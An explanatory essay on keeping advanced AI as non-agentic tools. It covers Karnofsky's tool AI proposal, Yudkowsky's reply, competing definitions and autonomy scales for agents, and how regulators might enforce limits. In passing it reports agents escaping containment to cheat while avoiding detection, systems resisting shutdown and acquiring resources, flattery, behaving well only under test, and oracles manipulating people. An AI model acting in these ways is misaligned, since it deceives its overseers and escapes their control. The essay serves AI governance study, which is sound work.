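# Restricting AI systems to non-agentic tools, and enforcing the restriction across many developers

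## What it would mean to restrict AI to non-agentic tools

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing and carrying out actions with limited human direction. Non-agentic AI, also called tool AI, returns information or predictions and leaves people to choose and carry out the actions. Some researchers and campaigners want the most capable AI systems to stay non-agentic, at least until someone knows how to control powerful agents. They worry mainly about loss of human control, because a very capable system that pursues a goal on its own could end up working against the people who started it. A system that only answers questions might give people much of the benefit with less of that danger.

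The proposal can work only if non-agentic AI is safer and someone can enforce the restriction on the companies that train AI systems, the groups that build products on them, and the people who use those products.

### One request, handled twice

Suppose someone types "plan my trip to Lisbon" into a chatbot. The chatbot's model, which is the trained neural network, takes in this text and produces text in response. Here it produces an itinerary with a morning flight, a hotel near the river, and a day in Sintra. Nothing outside the chat window changes until the traveller reads the plan and books whatever seems best on other websites.

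Now suppose the same request ends in a booked journey. The model still only produces text, but it sits inside a scaffold, which is ordinary code that feeds the model's outputs back to it and connects it to software tools. A software tool is a program that an AI system can call, such as a flight search, a calendar or a payment service. When the model outputs a search request in an agreed format, the scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the model's next input. The model outputs another request, and the loop continues, perhaps forty times, until the model outputs a message that the job is done. The traveller gets a confirmation number and a charge on a card. If the cheap fare vanished halfway through, the model's output settled what to do about it, and nobody consulted the traveller. (A chatbot that looks up train times also calls a software tool. Few people would call it an agent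 for that alone.)

Training matters as well as the scaffold. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio explains that developers first train a model to imitate an enormous quantity of human writing. They then apply reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The model produces many attempts, and the training process adjusts the network so that outputs leading to rewarded results become more likely. Developers reward correct answers to problems they can check, as well as answers that human raters like. In what Bengio calls "agentic training", they also reward the model for completing tasks that involve software tools and other people. For the Lisbon trip, that could mean thousands of practice bookings, with a reward for each one that ends in a valid ticket within the budget.

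The agency needed to book the journey therefore comes partly from a loop that a competent programmer could write quickly, and partly from training that mostly takes place at the company that made the model.

### Karnofsky's proposal

The idea of keeping advanced AI as a tool is older than today's language models. Its best-known early statement is *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (2012) by Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was a charity that worked on the theory of "Friendly" AI, meaning a superhuman agent with goals specified so carefully that people could safely let it act on its own. Karnofsky put the chance that switching on such an agent would end in disaster above 90%, even if a hundred of the world's best experts had checked the design. He also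 complained that the institute had overlooked the safer and much more ordinary alternative of building AI as a tool.

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The program scores many routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes that route can change the settings and see another. Karnofsky pointed out that the program is far better than he is at planning routes, but that nothing in it would lead it to trick him into taking one.

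He reduced the difference between a tool and an agent to two lines. Both programs start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they already have. The tool then displays that action to the user, along with its likely consequences and other actions that scored well. The agent executes it. A year earlier he had written the tool out as a short program, in an exchange of emails with the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn that the two men published as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011). Simplified, and with the agent's version of the last line added, it looks like this:

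```
goal = interpret(request)
for each action in possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    keep the action if its outcome scores highest on goal
report(best_action)       # the tool stops here
execute(best_action)      # the agent does this instead
```

Karnofsky distinguished this kind of tool from an oracle, which in the older literature is an AI system confined to answering questions. Writers often imagined an oracle as a powerful, isolated agent that had its own goals and might want to escape. Karnofsky's tool would have no goals, so it would not need to be confined.

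The argument depends on calculating and executing being separable. Karnofsky observed that programmers can separate them in nearly all existing software, and he suspected that intelligence in general works the same way, "though I am not highly confident". Tallinn mainly doubted the `predict` line. He argued that a function that predicts the whole world well enough to be useful must be enormously powerful. If somebody gave it a really hard question, such as an unsolved problem in mathematics, he asked what would guarantee that the computation had no harmful side effects, like taking over more hardware to find the answer. Karnofsky replied that prediction is a calculation on fixed data like any other, and that he could not see how it would interfere with the world. Neither had persuaded the other by the end of the exchange.

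Language models make the separation harder to rely on than it looked in 2012. One network does the interpreting, the predicting and whatever scoring takes place, and no programmer wrote out those steps. A developer can still delete the `execute` line, but it is much harder to confirm that accuracy alone determined what appears in the report. Bengio gives flattery as an everyday example. Raters often give higher marks to what people want to hear than to what is true, so training on their approval produces a model that flatters, even if it only answers questions.

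### Why agents seem more dangerous, and what tools would leave unsolved

The standard argument for fearing agents is based on instrumental goals, which are goals useful for reaching almost any other goal. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, list staying in operation, learning about one's surroundings and gaining control over them. Nobody has to program these goals in. An agent that has been switched off cannot finish its task, and one with more money and access has more ways to finish it, so a system that searches well for ways to succeed will tend to avoid shutdown and acquire resources. A booking agent might overdraw a card. By the same reasoning, a system more capable than people would tend to evade shutdown and conceal that aim until nobody could prevent it. The strength of this tendency depends on how capable and how goal-directed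 the system is. Bengio described possible recent examples in September 2026, when he wrote of agents that had escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks while trying to avoid detection. He offers goal-seeking as a hypothesis about the causes, and the incidents alone do not show whether it is correct.

If a predictor really has no goals, this argument does not apply to it. People could still misuse it, as advocates of tool AI have said from the beginning. Karnofsky told Tallinn that his imagined super-Maps would be "enormously dangerous" because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. He worried more about a person using it to take over the world than about the program itself.

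A user can also turn the tool into an agent. Tallinn described a trivial "master" program that repeatedly asks the predictor which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, then sends that data. Karnofsky answered that such a loop would "probably though not definitely" make an agent out of a tool. Fourteen years later, Bengio and colleagues described the same weakness in their own design. Someone could ask the system how to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, feed back what happened and ask again. They leave the problem to technical guardrails, security around the system, and law. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which sets out the current safety case for that design, also excludes deliberate misuse from its scope.

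A useful AI tool is also a good component for an agent, so designing tools to be non-agentic is not enough to enforce the restriction. Someone also has to stop people from assembling the tools into agents.

### From answering to acting

Karnofsky believed that a tool "ought to be our default picture" of how general AI would work. Language models fit that picture at first, when they reached a wide public as chatbots that answered questions and drafted text. Developers then connected the models to other software. In 2023, OpenAI gave programmers a standard way to have a model's output trigger their own code, and in late 2024, Anthropic introduced a common protocol for linking models to software tools. Companies were soon selling the resulting systems as agents.

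One participant in a 2023 forum discussion, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the chatbot boom. But the participant thought the writer Gwern Branwen, who had predicted that agents would prove more capable and more valuable than tools, was proving more accurate in the end.

Karnofsky underestimated how tempting it is to let a tool act on its own answers. In 2011 he wrote that Google Maps does not drive anyone's car unless the owner hooks the car up to it, which he called "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". A system administrator who commented under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described routinely writing programs that answer a question and, once they answer reliably, giving them the power to act with as little human input as possible. The administrator called this a natural progression, and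 said that learning to do it without making a mess had taken long experience and many errors.

Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents anyway to get ahead of rivals. In a reply given in full in the discussion thread *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), he argued that anyone reckless enough to do that would not bother with a theory of friendly goals either. He thought the right response would be security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents, but he did not say what those measures would be. Another commenter under the original post doubted that a law or a "gentleman's agreement" could hold once any student could afford the necessary computing power.

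### Who argues for it now

Bengio is the most prominent advocate. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that has since received CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a non-agentic design built around a predictor that learns to estimate how probable statements are. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, argues for tools over autonomous general AI. Michael Cohen, a co-author of Bengio's 2025 paper, has proposed with other colleagues to ban agents that plan over long horizons and exceed a certain level of capability.

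Some advocates of the restriction would accept agents. Bengio and colleagues proposed their predictor partly as a guardrail, to check the actions of agents built by others. When Wiblin (2026) interviewed him in April 2026, Bengio had come to believe that the predictor could itself become a capable agent and keep its safety guarantees. LawZero describes such extensions as part of its current research. On that view, the predictor stays non-agentic while people establish that they can trust it, and they may build agents later.

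Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, replied to Karnofsky in 2012. According to a summary on LessWrong, the forum where the debate took place, he argued that tool AI was about as hard to specify and make safe as an agent. The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* predicts that Scientist AI, the newer design, would run into the same alignment failures as agents. Other critics, whose objections Wiblin reports, suspect that the approach will be less solid in practice than on paper, or that it will arrive after the leading companies have moved too far ahead for it to matter.

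### Three places to apply a restriction

Restricting AI to tools could mean setting rules for how developers train models, what products may do, or how people use them. Each kind of rule would bind different people and fail in different ways.

A training rule binds model developers, and only a few companies train the leading models. It could forbid reinforcement learning on long tasks in the outside world. It could also be a partial restriction, and Bengio and colleagues mention narrowing what a system knows and limiting how far ahead it can plan. The predictor that LawZero describes is an extreme case, because its training never rewards it for the real-world consequences of its answers. But a training rule does not prevent someone else from writing a loop around the finished model. If the model is open-weight (its developer has published the trained parameters), outsiders can also add the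 training that the developer left out.

Product rules apply to the companies that build on a model. A travel app might be allowed to show flights but not pay for them, or might have to wait for the traveller to confirm each payment. An inspector can check much of this by opening the app. But the rules don't change the underlying model, so if its developer has already trained it to complete bookings, anyone with direct access to the model can bypass the app.

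The last group that rules could cover is deployers, the people and organisations who put the systems to work. An employer could forbid staff to leave an agent unattended with the company card, and a hospital could require a named person to approve every change to a patient's record. Rules on use can reach a homemade agent loop that no product rule covers. But they apply to by far the largest number of people, many of whom run these systems on private machines that nobody monitors.

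A single system can involve more than one of these. In LawZero's design, the training rule covers the predictor, separate code that people can audit handles actions such as searching, and a guardrail withholds any answer it rates as too risky. Whichever kind of rule it chose, a government or company would need a distinction between tools and agents that an inspector could apply. In practice the difference can be small. Suppose the travel app finds the flight, fills in the payment page and leaves only the last button to the traveller. By Karnofsky's contrast it is still a tool, even if the traveller presses the button every time without reading the page.

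## Definitions that separate tools from agents

The travel app with its one unpressed button is hard to classify because people draw the line between tools and agents in different places. Some definitions depend on what a system may do, others on how its developer trained it, and others on whether its behaviour would change if its actions had different effects. To apply these definitions, an inspector would have to examine the code around the model, the company's training records, and the results of an experiment, respectively. Many researchers have given up on a single line and use scales instead.

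One example can illustrate all of these definitions. A small charity's donor database is full of duplicate entries, and its office manager uses the same model in five ways.

1. Chat answer: the manager asks how to spot duplicates and reads the reply.
2. Search answer: the model can run a few web searches before it answers, for instance to check the rules on keeping donor records.
3. Script: the model writes a short program that merges duplicates, and the manager copies it to the office computer and runs it.
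4. Approved run: the scaffold can run the program on the database, but only after the manager clicks "approve". If the program fails, the scaffold passes the error message to the model, which writes a new version for approval.
5. Overnight run: the manager types "get the donor list in order by morning", gives the system access to the database and the office email, and goes home.

### What the system may do

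Karnofsky's distinction between reporting an action and executing it defines an agent by what it is permitted to do. Recent definitions add the loop in which a scaffold runs the model. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes a model on its own as stateless, because it keeps nothing after responding, and an agent as such a model inside a persistent loop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also uses the loop to distinguish an agent from a single prompt or a fixed workflow, but notes that self-driving cars, chess engines and rule-based automation have loops too. A law based on the loop would need a further condition, such as general-purpose ability, to avoid covering chess programs.

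A definition based on permissions can be broad or narrow. If access to any software tool makes a system an agent, the search answer comes from an agent and the script does not. That is a strange result, since a few searches mostly read web pages, while a badly written merge program can destroy years of donor history. (Searching is not entirely passive, though, because a query sends text to someone else's server and could include a donor's name.) If only the power to execute changes counts, the search answer no longer comes from an agent, but the approved run and overnight run still do.

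An inspector could find much of this in the scaffold's code, though it takes some care. *AgentFlow* (2026), a paper on analysing agent programs, describes a research agent whose only software tool is web search. A line of code lets it hand its work to a second agent that can send email, and a separate setting requires a person to approve every email. Standard analysis software traces function calls and the movement of data between variables, so it can miss both the handover and the approval setting. An inspector who checked only the research agent's list of software tools would wrongly conclude that its work could never lead to an email. Permissions are also easy to change after an inspection, because the approval requirement is a single setting.

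### How the developer trained it

Bengio and colleagues distinguish tools from agents by how they are trained. They describe an agentic AI as trained to pursue a goal, and Scientist AI as trained only to explain and predict. The corresponding test is whether any part of training rewarded outputs for their effects. A predictor scored against past weather records can't improve its score by changing the weather, because the records are already fixed. If a booking model is rewarded when an airline issues a ticket, training favors outputs that get tickets issued.

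This definition classifies all five uses of the charity's model the same way, because the model is the same. If the developer trained it on long tasks with software tools, even the chat answer comes from an agentic model. This fits the concern behind the definition, even if it seems odd for a paragraph about spreadsheets, because any tendencies the training produced are still in the network when nobody has connected it to a database.

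It is harder to decide what counts as a consequence. A program that checks mathematics answers changes nothing outside the computer, but when a human rates the answers, training rewards the system for an effect on a person, the rater's approval. A strict rule would therefore cover ordinary chatbots trained on human ratings, while a looser one would cover only systems trained on tasks in which they act.

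Even simple predictive algorithms can have an incentive to shift users' interests instead of predicting them better, depending on the training procedure, according to earlier work cited in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023). For example, a news site might retrain its predictor every night on what readers clicked that day. The predictor could then score well by making readers more predictable, although its developer asked only for accurate predictions. So an inspector would need to know where the training data came from and whether the system's own outputs had influenced it.

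Models are now developed in visibly distinct stages, so a rule could permit the first, in which a model learns to predict text, and forbid later training on tasks with software tools. But Bengio and colleagues do not consider text prediction safe in itself, because a model that imitates human writing may also imitate human goals, including self-preservation. If a model's training did not reward it for consequences, that would be some evidence that it is non-agentic, but not enough in their view.

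The inspector's evidence here would be the reward programs, the practice tasks, the instructions to raters and the logs of each training run. A finished network is a very large collection of numbers, and an inspector can't count on being able to work out its training history from them.

### Whether it would act differently if its actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a system is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is the rule that turns what a system observes into what it does. This definition requires neither a list of permissions nor a training history.

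Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9, and otherwise on the left. The mouse's chances of reaching the cheese are:

```
going right:  p*q + (1-p)*(1-q)  =  0.675 + 0.025  =  0.70
going left:   p*(1-q) + (1-p)*q  =  0.075 + 0.225  =  0.30
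```

The mouse goes right. An experimenter then changes *q* to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. The two chances swap, and a mouse seeking the cheese starts going left. The same would happen if the cheese were usually on the right again but the ice were so slippery that *p* fell to 0.25. A clockwork mouse that always ran right would do just as well in the original set-up, but it would not switch after either change.

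Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure. They separate each quantity, such as the mouse's position, from the mechanism that governs it, such as the slipperiness of the ice. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and records which others respond. If the mouse's decision rule responds to changes in the ice and the cheese, an algorithm can then identify its movement as a decision and the cheese as its objective. The procedure excludes things that look purposeful by accident, such as a rock that is the right size to block a pipe, because the rock would not grow if the pipe were wider.

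Google Maps shows how the definition differs from Karnofsky's. Suppose a driver always does the opposite of what the screen shows. A system trained to get that driver home quickly would learn to display the wrong turn so that the driver would take the right one. Google Maps would presumably still display the right turn, because the driver's habits are not part of what it calculates. It responds to traffic, but it does not choose its display for the effect on the driver. This property is close to what people want from a tool, and Karnofsky's two lines of code did not test for it.

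An inspector could run a similar test on the charity's model, using the manager's question about whether two entries belong to the same donor. One version of the question adds that a "yes" will permanently delete a record, and the other adds that nothing will happen. The evidence about the donor is the same in both. If the model's stated probability changes, the consequences of the answer are influencing the answer. Passing one such test proves little, since the model might respond to any number of other consequences.

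Whether something counts as an agent also depends on what the inspector includes in the system. Kenton and colleagues do not count a thermostat as an agent, because it will not adapt if somebody rewires the heater to cool the room. They do count the thermostat together with its design process, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. They treat the reinforcement learning process as an agent, but generally not the network it produces once training has stopped. They regard this dependence on what is included as an insight, because simple agents often get their goal-directedness from the process that made them.

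That last distinction is hard to apply to language models. The charity's model is a fixed function from text to text, so strictly speaking it never changes its policy. But in the overnight run, its input includes a record of everything that has happened so far. If the merge command silently does nothing, the next input shows that the duplicates are still there, and the model may output a different command. This counts as adaptation if the system is defined as the whole session, but not if it is defined as the network alone.

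### Scales instead of a line

Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree and list four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination. These are underspecification (reaching a goal without instructions on how to reach it), directness of impact (acting without a human in between), goal-directedness (behaving as if designed to achieve a measurable objective) and long-term planning. A researcher using a search engine for a literature review has to type the queries, choose the papers and write the text, while a more agentic system could produce the review from the topic alone. Chan and colleagues hold that many factory robots lack agency even though they run for long periods without an operator, because the robots operate strictly within the factory and affect only the product they are making.

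Computer scientists have no shared definition of an agent that a scale could refine. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compare seven definitions. A 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig counts anything that senses its environment and acts on it, which would include a thermostat. A 2023 definition by Shavit and colleagues excludes thermostats because it requires actions that consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile each system by grading it separately on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality.

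Efficacy, their term for how much a system can perceive and causally affect its environment, is the most useful of these for judging tools. The grade depends on the size of the impact and on where it occurs:

| Where the impact occurs | Observation only | Constrained | Intermediate | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated environment | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Through people only | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
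| Physical environment | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

A system that acts only by advising people can reach E.4, a higher level than a robot with constrained physical impact. A restriction that requires people to carry out every action could therefore still allow a very influential system. The grid also has no row that clearly fits a live donor database, which is neither a simulation nor a physical object. The physical row is the closest fit because the overnight run acts on the database with no human in between, but this choice is debatable.

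Bengio and colleagues use three factors: affordances (the range of actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. Their example of limited affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. A model on an isolated computer still has some affordances if people read its output. In the charity example, the model has more affordances in the overnight run than in the chat answer, but its intelligence and trained tendencies are the same.

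*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides the scale closest to one an official could use. It defines autonomy as how far a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and grades it by the role left to the user. It illustrates every level with the same request, for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy.

| Level | User's role | What happens with the report |
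|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans the work. The agent suggests searches and summarises papers on demand. |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both edit the plan and divide the tasks. The user can take over at any time. |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and leads, and regularly asks for the user's views. |
| L4 | Approver | The agent stops only for things like logins or sign-off on consequential actions. |
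| L5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report. The user can read the logs or shut it down. |

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form and carry out an intention. An agent that runs in the background all day but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that has many software tools but constantly asks its user for guidance has low autonomy and high agency. A developer can therefore lower a system's autonomy without making it less capable.

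Other organisations can adopt such levels directly. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, uses all five and sets stricter controls for the higher ones. But different scales use the same terms differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, includes one by Morris and colleagues in which "consultant" is level 2 and refers to the AI. Feng and colleagues use the word for the human at L3, so a contract that said "consultant level" could mean either. Morris and colleagues also use "agent" only for their top level, full autonomy.

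To check an agent's autonomy level, Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body issue autonomy certificates stating the highest level at which the agent may operate with a given model, set of software tools and environment. A change to any of these could invalidate the certificate. They consider reading the code a useful start but insufficient, because it does not show how user and agent interact. So they propose assisted evaluation, in which the evaluator first runs the agent on test tasks with no help and calls it L5 if it reaches a set pass mark. If it fails, the evaluator adds approvals, then consultation, and so on, until it passes.

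That procedure has a flaw for safety purposes. Suppose an unreliable agent never asks for permission and ruins the donor database overnight. It fails the unassisted round, so it does not get the L5 label, although it acted with no more supervision than a reliable agent would have. The evaluation measures how much help an agent needs to succeed. A regulator would also want to know how much the agent does before anyone can stop it.

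Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, proposes regulating agents by counting their actions rather than by measuring the computation used to train them, which existing rules often treat as a proxy for danger. He argues that this proxy misses agents whose abilities come mainly from extra computation while they run. He says that computation is also difficult to measure, because agents can store results, reuse them and work in parallel. An agent's actions are easier to observe than its effects on a complicated world. In the simplest version of his rule, if experience shows that all sequences of up to *T* − 1 actions have very low risk, then sequences of *T* actions have low risk, and regulators may allow them. They can then raise the limit one action at a time as evidence accumulates.

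### Does agency depend on who is looking?

The scales depend on agency being measurable. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without first making some arbitrary choices, which they call a reference frame. They start from four common conditions for agency: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal.

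Applying each condition requires a choice by the observer. Someone with a walking stick can count as one system or as a person plus a stick. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer puts in the causal model, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge about their own method. The goal condition is the hardest to settle, because any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees could be said to have the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees, and a rock could be said to have the goal of rolling downhill. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive on one reading and unchanging on another, which is the disagreement over the charity's frozen model.

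The choice of system boundary matters most in the charity example. If the system is only the network, it just turns text into text. If it includes the scaffold, it edits a database in the overnight run. If it also includes the manager, it also edits the database when the manager runs the script, since a person who copies and runs whatever the model writes is doing the scaffold's job.

Abel and colleagues present a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. If they are right, an inspector needs a convention to determine whether a system is an agent, and a law can supply one. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and speed limits work because everyone measures against the road. A statute therefore has to specify the boundary and the kind of adaptation that matters, because inspectors who choose for themselves will reach different conclusions.

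*Critique of Agent Model* (2026) takes nearly the opposite position, that genuine agency is a definite property and most current "agents" lack it. It argues that a true agent must have its goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning inside itself. The paper calls systems "agentic" if their competence comes from engineered workflows, and "agentive" if their capabilities arise from within. Downes (2026), in a short notice of the paper, quotes a passage describing an agent that continuously updates its own parameters from experience. The overnight run does not meet most of these requirements. Its goal comes from the manager, and the model's parameters do not change overnight.

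This description has some merit. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, agree that people still specify most of the goals of today's AI agents, which are free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans. But they draw a different conclusion, because they describe agency as a profile over seven capacities, including goal-directedness, planning and learning. They see little reason not to call even a sponge larva or a robot vacuum cleaner an agent, provided one remembers how limited their profiles are.

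The agentive standard is too demanding for a restriction on dangerous systems. The argument about instrumental goals applies to a system that searches well for ways to achieve a goal, whether or not a person supplied the goal. The term "workflow" also obscures who makes the plan. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) separates systems that follow a plan hard-coded by a developer from systems that form their own plan for a high-level goal. The manager who typed one sentence and went home supplied a goal but no workflow, so that system belongs in the second group.

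*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) recommends building agents whose goals, planning and self-regulation are internal to the model. At present, the predictive model is separate from the engineered software around it (the scaffold), and the paper observes that this separation makes governance easier but reduces performance somewhat. The recommendation matters more to an inspector than the paper's definition does, because if developers move control into the network, an inspector who reads the scaffold will find much less there.

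### The five uses compared

The table applies these definitions to the charity. It assumes that the developer used some agentic training and, for the autonomy levels, that the overnight run never stops to ask for approval. It treats the database as closest to a physical environment.

| Definition | Chat answer | Search answer | Script | Approved run | Overnight run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can call any software tool | Tool | Agent | Tool | Agent | Agent |
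| Can execute changes | Tool | Tool | Tool | Agent | Agent |
| Training rewarded consequences | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Causal test, training process included | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Causal test, single session | Tool, if only facts affect the answer | Agent, over its searches | Tool, unless the manager reports results back | Agent | Agent |
| Four characteristics of agency | Lowest | Low | Low | Higher | Highest |
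| Affordances | Fewest | Few | Few | More | Most |
| Efficacy | E.2 | E.2 | E.3 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Autonomy level | L1 | L1 | L1 | L1 to L4 | L5 |
| Actions in a row without a person | 1 | A few | 1 | 1 per approval | Possibly thousands |
| Agentive | No | No | No | No | No |

Every definition except the agentive standard classifies the overnight run as agentic or, if it is a scale, grades it highest of the five uses. The definitions disagree about the script and the approved run, even though both may run the same program on the same database with the same result. A rule about execution separates them because the manager pastes the script into a window but clicks a button to approve the run. The efficacy scale groups them together because in both cases the program affects the database only if a person decides to run it.

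The autonomy level of the approved run depends on who did the planning. Feng and colleagues describe approval at both L1 and L4, and the manager would see the same "approve" button in either case. At L1, the user directs the work, and the agent may suggest an action and wait for permission. At L4, the agent has planned everything and stops only for actions on its list of those that need approval.

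### Which definitions could become law

A legal definition of an agent has to depend on something an inspector can observe, and a developer should not be able to escape it with a trivial change. Defining agents by their power to execute changes best meets the first requirement, because an inspector can read and test a system's permissions. Product builders can also see what they must remove. The definition is weaker on the second requirement, because users can run the system's scripts by hand or write their own loop to execute its output. It also has to list which changes count, because otherwise it would prohibit ordinary actions such as a spreadsheet saving a file.

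A definition based on training would suit model developers, who know what they rewarded. It would be useless as guidance for deployers, because it cannot distinguish a chat answer from an overnight run by the same model. Its drafters would also have to specify whether human approval counts as a consequence.

The causal definition comes closest to capturing the property that makes agents worrying. If it were written into law, experts would keep disputing which variables to include and how much change counts as adaptation. It would work better as evidence, for instance when an inspector wants to challenge a developer's claim that a system is a pure predictor. Even then, Osogami warns, advanced agents may recognise a test and behave harmlessly until it ends.

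A scaffold could count consecutive actions and enforce a limit on them, but someone has to define what counts as one action. The charity's merge program might delete four thousand records, and the system ran it with one command. A developer facing a limit of ten actions would have an incentive to write longer programs. To prevent this, the limit would need to count changes to the database, but then the regulator would be measuring effects, which Osogami wanted to avoid.

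Autonomy levels could set different duties for different systems, much as the levels of driving automation do for cars. They are less convincing as a prohibition, because a single click of approval may be all that separates L4 from L5. Feng and colleagues argue that an agent that can earn money for itself once a user approves poses similar risks to one that needs no approval. They also worry about rubber-stamping, where users stop reading what they approve. A rule that relied on approval would have to cover how people give it, perhaps by requiring the scaffold to record what the approver saw and for how long. If the log contains two hundred approvals in ten minutes, the charity's approved run differs from its overnight run mainly in that the manager was present.

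## Formal arguments that a non-agentic AI would be safe

A person who approves an AI's plans can stop a bad one only if it looks bad. Yudkowsky based much of his 2012 reply to Karnofsky on this problem, and critics of oracle AIs raised versions of it too. The most developed response is Scientist AI, a proposal to train an AI without ever favouring an answer because of its effects. The proposal has included a theorem since July 2026.

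### Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky identified four parts of Karnofsky's short program that nobody knew how to write. These parts would work out what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions, find good plans without trying every possibility, and explain the chosen plan to the user. An agent needs most of them too, so he expected building a safe tool to require nearly the same expertise as building a safe agent.

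Planning is harder than the loop in Karnofsky's program suggests, because no computer can try every action. Anyone can calculate what a series of turns does to a Rubik's Cube, but by Yudkowsky's account, researchers needed some thirty years of mathematics and programming to find a method that solves any position in at most 20 moves. A tool that was better than people at such problems would have to do original research and write programs. Its recommendations would depend on both the user's goal and which plans its methods found easily.

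A tool's recommendations also have to be explained to its users. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but the recommendation came from a search through billions of move sequences. If a tool offered a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, biologists might have no way to check that the resulting protein would fold as promised. A developer could score plans on how well users understand them, but then the program would select its words for their effect on the reader. Yudkowsky borrowed a commenter's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that death is certain and near, the patient dies by suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. A program scored on accuracy could give this answer because the suicide makes it true, while one scored on results could lie whenever the lie leads to what it counts as a good result.

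Karnofsky replied in the comments that neither score was necessary. One fixed routine would print the plan and another would answer questions about the plan's effects, and neither would have a goal. Developers would read the output, change the program if the plan looked destructive, and carry out good plans by other means. They would automate more only once the program reliably produced safe plans. He thought this would be safer and faster than completing a theory of safety before running anything.

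Yudkowsky objected that a summary of a plan can omit the harm. For example, a plan to free up computer storage might overwrite everybody's music. A summary routine that assigns no value to music may leave out the loss, while one that lists every change to every file would produce a report too long for anyone to finish. The routine therefore has to reflect what people care about, which is one of the problems the tool was supposed to avoid. Karnofsky pointed out that engineers often solve milder versions of this problem. Nobody could follow Google Maps' calculations, for instance, but the map makes the result clear. Yudkowsky countered with the example of the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like. The entry blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be much harder to work out why it recommended a particular film.

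Karnofsky's method suits tools whose mistakes show up quickly and do limited damage. For example, a driver finds out within the hour that a route was bad, but the developers would have to know in advance which questions to ask about a fifty-year economic plan.

### How an answer can steer people

Karnofsky set oracles aside because the tool he imagined had no goals to confine. But some of the problems researchers found with oracles also apply to tools.

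*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) studies ways to control an oracle, a system that acts only by answering questions, and finds even this narrow approach difficult. According to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, the paper considers social engineering, where the oracle manipulates the people around it, and the problem of deciding which questions are safe to ask. Locking the computer in a room doesn't solve either problem, because the answers have to leave the room to be useful.

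The forum post *Tools versus agents* describes a subtler effect that can occur even if the tool has no goal. Most plans work better if the system that made them also supervises them, so a tool that ranks plans by how well they work will favour plans that have people return to it for more advice. A hospital that asked for shorter waiting times might get a plan in which the tool redraws the staff rota every morning. After a few years of such sensible recommendations, the staff might be unable to run the hospital without the tool.

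According to SuperSummary's study guide, Bostrom also warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a tool AI may seem safe while its powerful internal search for plans finds dangerous solutions or develops agent-like behaviour. For example, a search for the surest way to end spam email might rank "shut down every mail server" first, because the score left out everything else people use email for. One participant in an online reading group on the book, *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, took Bostrom to mean that a strong enough search process is "more or less a goal". The Alignment Forum's *Oracle AI* describes a broader argument that picking out correct beliefs from many incorrect ones is already optimisation toward a goal. That argument is too broad, because it would also apply to a program that finds square roots, which picks the correct answer from many wrong ones but does not pick it for its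 effect on anybody.

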